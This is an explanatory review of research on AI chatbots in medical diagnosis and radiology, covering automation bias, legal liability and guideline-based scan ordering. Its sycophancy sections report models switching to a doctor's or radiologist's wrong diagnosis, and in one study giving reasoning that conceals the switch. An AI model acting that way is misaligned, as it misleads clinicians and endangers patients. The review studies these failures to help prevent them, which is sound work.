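Qazi and colleagues in Lahore planted errors in full diagnostic recommendations in a trial that ran from June to August 2025. They described it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, before *NEJM AI* published it in 2026. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered writing prompts and critically evaluating a model's output.

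The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation, conventional references, or both. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors serious enough to matter to a patient.

Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the altered set. After statistical adjustment, Qazi and colleagues put the difference at 14.0 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the altered set, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

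These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the altered set was unchanged. If the six cases were equally hard and both groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the physicians' first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, a drop of 29 points from 90.5%.

Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the errors did not affect the others, the drop among those who consulted it was about 41 points.

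These physicians lost a good deal of accuracy even though they could choose whether to request the advice. They also had other references and an average of more than 12 minutes per case to use them. Gaube's team had suggested that doctors might rely less on advice they have to request, which may still be true.

As in the Ankara trial, nobody worked without AI advice. The physicians with altered advice received three harmful recommendations and also missed out on three helpful ones, so the trial cannot show whether they did worse than they would have with no chatbot.

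### Whether training helps

The trial showed that 20 hours of AI training did not remove the problem, but it did not show whether the training reduced it. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 25.

To measure how well training protects physicians from bad advice, researchers could randomly assign them to take the course or not, then give half of each group advice with planted errors. If the errors lowered scores by 25 points among untrained physicians and 14 among trained ones, the course would have prevented 11 points of harm. Researchers would also need to check how often trained physicians rejected good advice, since a course that made them suspicious of everything would reduce the harm from errors but also some of the benefit of correct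 advice.

The content of the training probably matters too. The ten-minute tutorial in Munich taught residents to describe a scan well, which helps a model answer better but does little to help residents recognize when it is wrong. Sánchez suggests that doctors practice listing possible diagnoses before they consult the model, checking explicitly whenever they disagree with it, and occasionally working without it. How these habits affect diagnosis is still unknown.

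The participants were general physicians, not radiologists, and their cases were entirely text. The result is most relevant after a radiologist has described a finding, when she and a text-based chatbot both reason from the description to a list of diseases. Unlike these physicians, she can return to the scan and look for a feature that would decide between two diagnoses, but this helps only if the scan shows such a feature and she knows what to look for. The trial therefore gives good reason to expect that wrong advice would mislead some radiologists too, but it doesn't show how many.

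### A traffic light for the advice

In 2026, the same group tested a remedy with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The physicians received a note on the model's accuracy on a standard set of test questions, and a traffic-light rating of its advice, averaged from three other language models. With these signals, the physicians' scores rose by 7.6 points.

The benchmark note reminds a doctor that the model makes mistakes, but it is the same for every patient. If it lowers her trust in all the advice equally, she will reject more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. The traffic light is more useful in principle because it can change from case to case.

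For example, suppose ChatGPT diagnoses a brain abscess and the other models put the chance that it is right at 90%, 85% and 80%. The average is 85%, so the doctor sees a green light. For the next patient, ChatGPT diagnoses lymphoma, and the other models' estimates are 50%, 30% and 10%. The average is 30%, so she sees a red light and takes a second look. (These numbers and the color cutoff are invented.) The light helps her decide where to spend her limited time, although it doesn't give her the right diagnosis.

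The physicians received both signals, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the 7.6-point gain. Comparing that gain with the 14.0-point loss in the first trial also cannot show how much of the harm the signals undo. The second trial used a different model and different numbers of physicians, and it measured the effect of a warning, whereas the first compared altered with unaltered advice.

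The signal can fail when the models make the same mistake. Suppose each of the three checking models approves a wrong diagnosis 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve it in only 0.8% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, all three approve it in 20% of cases, and three models give no more protection than one. Real models probably fall in between, since their developers train them on much of the same text.

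In radiology, the models may also share a faulty description. If a resident wrongly describes a lesion as "juxtacortical" and ChatGPT suggests multiple sclerosis, the other three models may well give the same answer, which would seem to confirm a mistake that began with her wording. Adding models therefore does little to correct a misleading description. A colleague who looks at the scan would be a more independent check.

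Planted errors are likely to make disagreement between models look like a better warning of a wrong diagnosis than it is. When a researcher replaces ChatGPT's correct diagnosis with a wrong one, nothing in particular leads the other models to the same mistake, so they will often give a different diagnosis. But if ChatGPT makes the mistake itself, something in the case has misled it and may mislead the other models too.

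The usefulness of a red light also depends on how common errors are. Suppose the signal turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the advice is wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 400 justified red lights and 50 false alarms. If only 5% is wrong, they produce 40 justified red lights and 95 false alarms. Most warnings are then false, and a doctor may begin to ignore them.

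### How planted errors differ from real ones

The frequency of planted errors is the easiest difference to allow for, by scaling the results to a realistic error rate, as with Dratsch's mammograms. If a wrong recommendation lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis by 29 percentage points, a chatbot's errors lower average accuracy by about 1.5 points when it is wrong in 5% of cases and by about six when it is wrong in 20%. A patient whose doctor receives a wrong recommendation faces the same danger at either error rate, unless the doctor has become more or less watchful.

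A planted error may also be too easy to spot, which is a harder problem to deal with. Only the advice has been changed, so the case still points to the right diagnosis. Real errors tend to occur when the case itself is misleading, and the doctor may then be drawn to the same wrong answer and be less likely to catch the error.

However, when a chatbot makes a real error on a misleading case, the doctor is less likely to have had the right answer to begin with. Suppose she is right in 80% of ordinary cases unaided, and planted errors make her abandon 35% of those correct answers. That gives 28 harmful reversals per 100 wrong recommendations. Suppose she is right in only 40% of misleading cases, and real errors make her abandon 60% of those correct answers. That gives 24. In this example, the real errors are much more persuasive but do slightly less damage.

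Planted errors can also be unusually hard to spot. Real chatbot mistakes sometimes include a giveaway, like the pictures of India's prime minister in Munich, which a researcher writing a wrong recommendation by hand would probably leave out. The size of the errors also matters in Ankara, where every wrong estimate was off by at least 33 points and fell into a different risk category. An estimate off by 10 points would be harder to notice but also less likely to change what a resident does.

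Because of these differences, the trials are more useful for comparing people or safeguards than for predicting harm. Even comparisons can be misleading if the errors favor one side, as with the traffic light. One solution is to collect mistakes that a model really made and present them alongside correct advice on the same cases. Doctors would then face realistic errors, and researchers would still control who saw them.

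### The legal risk of overruling the AI

Participants in these trials could not be sued for disagreeing with the AI. In clinical practice, a radiologist who wrongly overrules it may find it harder to defend herself in a lawsuit than if she had never used it.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They considered two hypothetical lawsuits, one against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain and one against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of the facts. One version did not mention AI, and in the others the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too. Some participants also learned the AI's error rates.

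The table shows how often participants sided with the plaintiff, the party suing the radiologist, over the missed brain bleed.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clear is wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the chest case, 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the lung cancer the radiologist missed. Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right, and that learning about its mistakes makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it.

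The scenarios covered only radiologists who had missed something. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm is not sued for it, so the threat of a lawsuit only discourages dismissing the AI's marks. If she dismisses 100 doubtful marks and 95 are false alarms, the other five could lead to lawsuits, and the AI's mark would make each one harder to defend. She can protect herself by ordering another scan for all 100 patients, although 95 don't need it. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. The experiment did not measure whether radiologists respond this way.

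The participants judged hypothetical cases, so a real jury that hears expert witnesses and deliberates might reach different verdicts. The AI in the scenarios also reported whether one abnormality was present, as conventional imaging software does. A chatbot could put a radiologist in a more awkward position by listing more diseases than she can pursue. If one she didn't pursue proves to be the right diagnosis, a lawyer could point out that the AI had named it. But jurors might care less about the seventh disease on a list than about a mark on a scan.

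Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after accepting a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026), Bettelheim reports that the developer of a heart-screening tool avoided liability in an Alabama wrongful-death case because its license left final medical decisions to doctors.

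In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants hospitals and vendors to take responsibility when they require doctors to use a particular product. Such laws might do little for a radiologist who consults a public chatbot that nobody required her to use and that its developers did not build to interpret scans.

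A written record may help her more. Sánchez reports that the ethicist Daniel Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and to give a reason other than the fact that the AI made it. A radiologist who rejects multiple sclerosis could write that the nodules look bubbly and take up no contrast. She has to check the scan to write that, and checking the scan is also the best way to catch a wrong suggestion. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein and colleagues have since found that doctors could reduce their malpractice risk by double-checking AI results, if they have time.

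## When the doctor's own guess misleads the chatbot

A radiologist who types "I think this is a metastasis" below her description of a brain lesion has told the chatbot which answer she expects. If it merely repeats her diagnosis, she may feel that a second reader has confirmed it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) attributes it to training that rewards a model for answers people approve of, whether or not those answers are true. The residents in Munich sometimes misled the chatbot with an inaccurate description, but a stated suspicion can mislead it even when the description is perfect.

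### A specialist's name on a wrong diagnosis

Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, tested five chatbots on 200 teaching cases involving the teeth, jaws and face. Half the cases included an image and half were text only. Each chatbot received every case three times, always in a new conversation, which produced 3,000 responses.

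The neutral prompt asked for the most likely diagnosis, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a brief explanation. The misleading prompt added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a wrong diagnosis. The authoritative prompt attributed the same wrong diagnosis to an oral and maxillofacial radiologist. Two specialists had checked that each wrong diagnosis was plausible.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, misleading | Accuracy, authoritative | Correct diagnoses abandoned, authoritative |
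|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5% | 43.5% | 28.5% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 65.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% | 51.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 50.5% | 39.5% | 33.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 33.0% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 44.0% | 28.3% |

The last column shows how often a model that was right under the neutral prompt switched to the specialist's wrong diagnosis, the model's equivalent of a harmful reversal. Across the five models, this happened with roughly 240 of 588 correct diagnoses. Gemini was the most accurate model under the neutral prompt but lost the most accuracy under the authoritative one, so an ordinary accuracy ranking doesn't show which chatbot is most likely to contradict a mistaken doctor.

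Models also switched from one wrong diagnosis to another. In an example from the paper, the patient has an ameloblastoma, a tumor of the jaw. A model that first answers "odontogenic myxoma" switches to "central giant cell granuloma" when the prompt gives that as the specialist's opinion. Its accuracy stays the same, but to a doctor who suspected a granuloma, the new answer seems to confirm her guess.

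Deferring to a radiologist would often help a model that is right in 59% of cases, because the radiologist is probably right more often. In this experiment the specialist was always wrong, so the results overstate how much accuracy would drop in a clinic where most suspicions are correct. But a doctor who asks for a second opinion wants to know what the findings suggest without her guess, and she can't learn that from a model that defers to her.

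The models' confidence scores were little help in spotting wrong answers. Average confidence fell from 89.6 under the neutral prompt to 76.7 under the authoritative one, while accuracy fell from 58.8% to 35.5%. Under the authoritative prompt, confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

Geduk and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or sycophancy between image-based and text-based cases. However, the two sets contained different cases, so a difference in difficulty could have hidden an effect of the images. Images made models much more vulnerable in a University of Toronto study described in RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*. Ten models answered 400 exam-style questions with four options each. A confident, expert-like statement lowered their average accuracy from 84.8% to 63.7% on text questions and from 59.5% to 14.6% on questions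 with images. That last score is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the statement must have steered the models towards wrong answers.

One possible reason is that models often rely more on text than on the image. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 whether chest X-rays were normal. It was right 83% of the time when it also received the patient's clinical text, but 18% of the time when the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. When the researchers swapped the X-ray and kept the text, GPT-5 still gave its original answer about as often as before. A doctor's guess also reaches the model as text, so it may outweigh what the model detects in the image.

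The percentages from the dental study may not apply to other settings, because the prompts were in Turkish, each chatbot answered each prompt only once, and the researchers left the extended reasoning modes off. Newer models may also be less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients pressed nine models to accept a wrong diagnosis that closely resembled the right one. The models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. But a patient's opinion may influence the models less than a radiologist's, so these figures probably don't show how the same models would respond to a doctor.

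### False findings from a tool and from a radiologist

In August 2026, Roy and colleagues audited imaging agents, models that can call other software. They gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone, then answered again after receiving a finding that contradicted the correct answer. In one version, the false finding came from an image-analysis tool that the agent could choose to call. In the other, a message attributed it to a radiologist.

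| Model | Right at first | Gave up the right answer, tool | Gave up the right answer, radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

Opus 5 almost always kept its answer when the tool contradicted it, but usually abandoned it when the radiologist did. The radiologist's authority may explain only part of this difference, because the tool's finding arrived as structured data, and only if the agent called the tool. Sonnet 5 never saw the false finding in seven of its 15 cases because it didn't call the tool. A cleaner test would send the same message twice, attributed once to a tool and once to a radiologist.

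This was a pilot. Roy and colleagues had planned to use 251 questions, but each model had only 13 to 18 usable cases, so each percentage could easily be off by 20 points. Even so, the difference between one and 10 of Opus 5's 13 cases is unlikely to be due to chance.

The agents' written reasons did not show that their answers had changed. On one chest X-ray, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had their normal dome shape, with no sign of overexpanded lungs. Given the same image and the false claim, it described overexpanded lungs and a flattened diaphragm, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". A doctor who saw only the second answer would think the model had found the signs for itself. Another Claude model checked the agents' reasons and judged that they almost never mentioned a conflict with the radiologist's claim, although no human verified its judgments.

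A model can also object to a false claim and then accept it. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), a scripted user argued with four small open models for up to ten messages, sometimes attaching a fake prescription that stated the wrong answer. The models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers about radiology images. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription as evidence and kept its correct answer, but in 40% of those it later switched. A doctor who tests a chatbot by repeatedly insisting that it is wrong may therefore learn little from a changed answer.

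### What the chatbot's agreement is worth

Suppose a radiologist suspects a metastasis and puts the chance at 60%. Of 100 such patients, 60 have a metastasis and 40 have something else. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a metastasis after the chatbot agrees is the proportion of patients with a metastasis among all those for whom it agrees.

A chatbot that always repeats the doctor's guess of metastasis agrees with her for all 60 patients who have one and all 40 who don't. The chance of metastasis after the chatbot agrees is therefore 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%, the same as before. Its agreement should not change her estimate, however good its reasons sound.

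Now suppose a second chatbot judges only the findings. It suggests a metastasis for 80% of patients who have one and 20% of those who don't, so it agrees with her for 48 of the 60 patients with a metastasis and 8 of the 40 without. Its agreement raises the chance of a metastasis from 60% to 48 / (48 + 8), or 86%.

A third chatbot repeats her guess half the time and bases its answer on the findings the other half. It agrees with her on 30 + 24 = 54 of the patients with a metastasis and 20 + 4 = 24 of those without one.

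| How often the chatbot repeats her guess regardless | Agrees, of 60 with a metastasis | Agrees, of 40 without | Chance of a metastasis after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 48 | 8 | 86% |
| Half the time | 54 | 24 | 69% |
| Always | 60 | 40 | 60% |

If she mistakes the third chatbot for an independent reader, she will believe she is 86% likely to be right when the true figure is 69%. She may skip a test she would otherwise have ordered.

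When the third chatbot, which is partly sycophantic, disagrees with the doctor, its objection deserves as much attention as the independent chatbot's. It disagrees for 6 patients with a metastasis and 16 without, which lowers the chance of a metastasis to 6 / 22, or 27%. The independent chatbot disagrees for 12 and 32, which also gives 27%. But the third chatbot disagrees only half as often, so it objects to 16 of her 40 wrong guesses, compared with 32 for the independent one.

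Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how often a model agrees with right guesses as well as wrong ones, and Geduk's and Roy's experiments measured only agreement with wrong ones. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured both, using 61 written cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and simulated arguments from a clinician. GPT-4o switched 100% of the time when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, and 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one.

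When a chatbot switches to the doctor's answer, the doctor's prior odds of being right are multiplied by the ratio of its switching rates for correct and incorrect arguments. For GPT-4o the ratio is about 1.03, so a switch would raise a 60% estimate to less than 61%. Versions of GPT-5 with reasoning turned on switched after about 27% of correct arguments and 6–7% of incorrect ones. That ratio is about four, enough to raise 60% to about 86%. But these versions also failed to switch after nearly three quarters of the correct arguments.

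The calculation also assumes that the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. If both rely on the same faulty description, the doctor's diagnosis is less than 86% likely to be right even when the independent chatbot agrees with it.

### Keeping the suspicion out of the prompt

A doctor can describe the findings and ask for possible diagnoses before naming her own suspicion, so that her guess does not influence the model's list. She can still discuss her idea afterwards. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order when a model agrees too easily.

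The doctor should still include the patient's history. A previous breast cancer is evidence, and leaving it out would make the chatbot's answer worse. The chatbot doesn't need her conclusion from that evidence, such as "I think this is a metastasis", though the details she chooses to include may still hint at what she suspects.

Withholding a correct guess makes the chatbot less likely to list the right diagnosis. In the *New England Journal* cases, an expert's reasoning raised the share of lists with the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the models copied it, while wrong reasoning lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points. But a doctor who already has the right diagnosis in mind gains little from seeing it copied, so she loses less by withholding it than the 20.4 points suggest.

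Telling the model to reach its own conclusion is a less reliable precaution. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) added a draft report with a wrong finding to 73 chest X-rays that GPT-5.5 had classified correctly. The model switched to a wrong answer in 76.7% of cases. Telling it to treat the image as the main evidence barely changed the rate (75.3%), but telling it to prefer the image when the image and report disagreed cut the rate to 41.1%. In the Toronto study, telling models to look for misleading cues and ignore them recovered about 16 of the 45 points they had lost on questions with images.

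When a doctor shares her reasoning with the chatbot, it may help if she also admits doubt. Lopez and colleagues found that, with GPT-5's reasoning mode off, wrong reasoning from the clinician lowered the share of the model's diagnosis lists that included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident eliminated this drop, and the model still benefited from correct reasoning.

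No published trial appears to have tested whether radiologists reach better diagnoses when they describe the findings first. Geduk and colleagues suggest starting with a neutral prompt, but note that they did not test this. The closest trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to consult a customized GPT-4 either before or after forming their own opinion. Those who consulted it afterwards pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The system was instructed to analyze the case before considering those answers, but in the transcripts, the answers appeared to influence it anyway.

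Physicians who consulted the model first scored 85% overall and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Those who consulted it first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, the order also determined whether physicians saw the model's answer before forming an opinion, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of keeping the physician's guess out of the prompt.

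Forming an opinion first seems to make radiologists rely less on a computer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), radiologists who gave a provisional reading before seeing conventional software's findings agreed with the software less than those who saw the findings from the start. The provisional readings were not entered into the software, so they could not influence its findings. A radiologist can likewise keep her diagnosis from influencing a chatbot by writing it in her own notes and putting only the findings and history in the prompt. A trial could compare this with including her diagnosis in the prompt, using the same scans and having every radiologist form an opinion first.

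## Choosing the scan, the protocol and the follow-up

Expert groups have written guidelines for many decisions about scans, such as which examination to order, how to perform it and when to repeat it. A doctor can therefore check a chatbot's advice on these decisions against a published recommendation, which is seldom possible when the question is which disease a patient has. Researchers can also score the advice without waiting for a biopsy.

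### The appropriateness criteria

Many tests of chatbots on ordering scans use the Appropriateness Criteria of the American College of Radiology (ACR), which date from 1993. Expert panels review the research on a clinical problem and update their advice every year. The ACR says the latest edition covers 277 topics. Each topic has several variants for different kinds of patient, and for each variant the panel rates the possible examinations as "usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate".

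One topic in the criteria is suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If the patient's symptoms make a clot unlikely or only moderately likely, and a D-dimer blood test is negative, the criteria recommend no scan. A positive result can change that recommendation to CT. If a clot is very likely, the criteria recommend either CT of the lung arteries or a scan that compares air flow with blood flow in the lungs.

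Much of the advice is about what not to order. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (Tziakouri and Menolascina, 2025) trained a small model on 30 of the topics, and about 64% of the ratings in its data were "usually not appropriate". It also cites a 2009 survey in which hardly any clinicians used the criteria as their main resource. A chatbot that applied the criteria correctly could therefore be useful.

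### From memory to the guideline text

Researchers first tested ChatGPT against the criteria in early 2023, on breast cancer screening and breast pain. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds ChatGPT 4 Excels at Picking the Right Imaging Tests* explains that a family doctor may not know whether a patient with breast pain needs an ultrasound, a mammogram or an MRI. When given a list of examinations to judge, ChatGPT was right 88.9% of the time for screening but only 58.3% for breast pain. It also recommended imaging in the one scenario where the criteria advised none.

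A team in Freiburg then gave a chatbot the criteria as reference text, so it could look up the relevant passage before answering. Radiology Business' *Providing chatbots with guideline context significantly improves their imaging recs* reports that a later version, built on GPT-4, applied the criteria better than generic chatbots and general radiologists did.

Newer models still seem to need the guideline text. In *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines*, Pambudi and Menolascina (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for every examination that the criteria rate as usually appropriate for a patient. It gave exactly the right set in 14% of cases from memory and 81% with a search tool that found the matching variant. A model that named only two of three suitable scans got no credit. The cases were also easy for the search tool to match, because another model had written them from the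 guideline's variants, which real patients don't always fit.

In *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, Yao, Chae and colleagues (2025) used a similar method with Claude Sonnet 3.5. They asked the model which ACR topic fitted the patient, and ordinary software then looked up the recommended scans. This worked far better than asking the model for a scan directly.

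They also tested whether the advice helped people. Twenty-three medical students and seven emergency medicine residents chose a scan, or no scan, for 50 simulated patients, at about one minute per case. Each participant saw Claude's recommendation for a random half of the cases. Participants chose correctly 15.8% of the time without it and 25.0% with it. The statistically adjusted gain was 8.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 14.0).

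The low scores partly reflect the task, because participants had to pick from an alphabetical list of 1,150 examinations. The answer key was also crude, because Yao and colleagues kept only one typical variant per topic. For pulmonary embolism, they kept the variant in which a clot is very likely, so a participant who sensibly withheld a scan from a low-risk patient could lose the point.

Claude's recommendations raised agreement with Claude by about 14 points but accuracy by only eight, so much of the extra agreement did not correct a wrong answer. Participants probably still left good advice unused. On 117 admission notes from the hospital that supplied the simulated cases, Claude alone scored 58.0%, while the scans the patients' doctors had ordered scored 39.3%.

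### Eight hundred CT protocols

Once a doctor has requested a CT scan, someone has to choose the protocol, which specifies details such as how many times to scan the patient after injecting contrast dye. Imaging a liver tumor may require five rounds of images, while a routine scan needs one. Too few rounds can leave the doctor's question unanswered, and too many expose the patient to needless radiation.

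Kanemaru, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Large Language Model in CT Protocol Assignment*, measured how a model affected protocol choice at a hospital in Tokyo. Two residents with three months of imaging experience and two radiologists with three years each chose among 12 protocols for 400 requests. They saw only the patient's age, the body region and the reason for the scan. All four handled every request twice, at least two weeks apart, once alone and once with the model's top two suggestions on screen. The researchers alternated the order between blocks of 100 cases, unlike in Aachen, where the ChatGPT condition always came second.

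The two radiologists together covered 800 requests, as did the two residents. A "suboptimal" protocol made little difference to the patient, while an "incorrect" one noticeably compromised the examination.

| | Optimal | Suboptimal | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 736 | 28 | 36 |
| Radiologists with the model | 741 | 23 | 36 |
| Residents alone | 729 | 16 | 55 |
| Residents with the model | 750 | 19 | 31 |
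| Model alone | 738 | 22 | 40 |

The residents' improvement was statistically significant, but the radiologists' was not. With the model, the residents made slightly more optimal choices than either the radiologists or the model alone. Residents also worked 14% faster and radiologists 12% faster, saving one or two seconds per request, or two to three minutes over a day of 100 requests.

The residents' net gain of 21 optimal choices combines improvements and errors. In 34 cases they chose an incorrect protocol alone and the optimal one with the model, and in 12 cases the reverse happened. One of those 12 cases involved a 46-year-old with fever and joint pain. The request was to look for blood clots and other sources of inflammation, and a resident working alone correctly chose the routine protocol. The model suggested the protocol for clots in the lungs, and after seeing that suggestion the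 resident chose it too. As in Aachen, some of these 46 changes would probably have happened without the model.

In the paper, radiologists chose a wrong protocol in 18 cases where the model's first suggestion was right, and residents did so in 16. Readers passed over good suggestions in these cases, so they should not be counted as cases in which the model helped. The first suggestion was wrong in 62 cases, and the paper states that radiologists correctly overruled it in 36 of them and residents in 39.

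Taken literally, these figures would give the radiologists 756 optimal choices (738 − 18 + 36), not 741. They fit the totals if "overruled" includes cases where a reader rejected the model's protocol but chose another wrong one. On that reading, the radiologists accepted 26 of the 62 wrong suggestions and the residents accepted 23, roughly four in ten for each group.

Errors were probably easier to catch in the display than they would be in a chatbot's answer. In about half of the 62 cases, the right protocol was the model's second suggestion, so the reader could see it next to the wrong one. Kanemaru and colleagues had also told the readers how often the model was right in an earlier test and which protocols it tended to confuse.

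The model was a version of BERT, an older kind of language model, rather than a chatbot. It sorted requests into the 12 categories and wrote no explanations. The researchers had fine-tuned it (trained it further for this task) on 2,829 of the hospital's own requests. The study therefore shows what adapting a model to one hospital can achieve, but does not measure the effect of an off-the-shelf chatbot.

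*GPT-4 for automated sequence-level determination of MRI protocols* (Terzis, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) tested a model without such training. GPT-4 wrote protocols for 100 MRI requests, and specialists rated them about as highly as those of a resident with two years' MRI experience, but below those of one with five. It typically left out one necessary set of images and added one unnecessary set. No doctor used its advice, so the results do not show whether a resident would have noticed the missing images.

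### When to scan again

Radiologists often advise a follow-up scan, for example to check whether a small nodule has grown. In *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports*, Kaya, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 100 CT and MRI reports, mostly about cancer, to a resident with five years' experience, a board-certified radiologist with eight, and GPT-4o. Each had to recommend a type of scan and a date. Two senior radiologists, who did not know who had written each answer, compared the answers with published guidelines.

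| Out of 100 reports | GPT-4o | Resident | Board-certified radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing exactly right | 57 | 46 | 59 |
| Timing partly right, harm unlikely | 39 | 29 | 31 |
| Timing wrong, potentially harmful | 4 | 25 | 10 |
| Right type of scan | 90 | 94 | 95 |
| Covered every finding that needed follow-up | 92 | 91 | 80 |

GPT-4o's timing was right or partly right in 96 cases, but exactly right in only 57, about the same as the radiologist's. Partly right meant that the suggested period overlapped with the guideline's, which may favor wide ranges. GPT-4o did worst on head and neck scans, where its timing was exactly right in 8 of 25 cases, compared with 16 for the resident and 14 for the radiologist. Kaya and colleagues suggest that guidelines for that region are less uniform. The comparison included only one resident and one radiologist, so it may also reflect their personal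 habits.

Neither reader saw GPT-4o's recommendations, so the experiment did not test whether seeing them would change a doctor's mind. In each of 20 reports, the radiologist missed at least one finding that needed follow-up, so the model might have been a useful reminder. It might also have led him to replace a suitable scan with an unsuitable one.

As with ordering scans, a model may give better follow-up advice when it has the guideline, but the format matters. Kaya and colleagues cite a study of pancreatic cysts in which GPT-4o's recommendations were right 40–42% of the time without the guideline, 90–92% when it received the guideline's flowcharts and tables, and only 24–25% when it retrieved passages of plain text instead.

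### Checking advice against the guideline

Suppose a chatbot recommends CT for a patient who probably has no clot in the lungs and whose D-dimer test is negative. The doctor can check this against the right variant in the ACR topic, which recommends no scan. She could not look up whether a particular brain lesion is a harmless growth or multiple sclerosis in the same way.

An invented guideline entry is also easy to catch, because a doctor who searches for it will see at once that it doesn't exist. In *Can ChatGPT and Gemini justify brain CT referrals?*, Potočnik, Thomas and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to match a request to an entry in the European guideline iGuide. It answered "Weakness—acute, unilateral", which is not in the database.

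This protection depends on the doctor checking the answer against the guideline. A doctor who consults a chatbot to avoid reading a long guideline may not open the guideline at all, especially if automation bias makes the answer seem reliable.

Even a doctor who checks may choose the wrong variant if the request leaves out an important fact. Potočnik and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Gemini on 143 real requests for brain CT from Ireland. ChatGPT-4 misjudged whether the scan was justified in 47% of cases, and Gemini in 45%. They agreed with human experts on about three quarters of the complete requests, but on only 40% and 44%, respectively, of the 91 ambiguous ones. The MRI protocol study excluded 15 requests because they contained too little history, so GPT-4's score there probably overstates how well it would handle everyday requests.

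A chatbot can rely on a guideline that is out of date or meant for another country. The ACR criteria had 227 topics in April 2023, according to ITN's *ACR releases four new topics and 11 revised topics* (2023). They now have 50 more, and the last two updates added 21 topics and revised 14. Changes made after a model was trained are missing from its training data, and a tool that relies on a stored copy of the criteria will miss them until someone replaces the copy.

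Guidelines also differ between countries. For a suspected stroke, US guidance favors a quick CT to rule out bleeding, while French practice emphasizes early MRI. In *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which US and other guidelines conflict. Models from the United States, France and China each followed the US guideline in 27 of them, and asking in French barely changed this.

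The models followed a non-US guideline in only 9 to 11 of 30 cases when the question named it, and in 24 to 27 when the document was attached. A French doctor who searches for support for the chatbot's advice may well find it in an American guideline, so she needs to start from the guideline that applies in her hospital.

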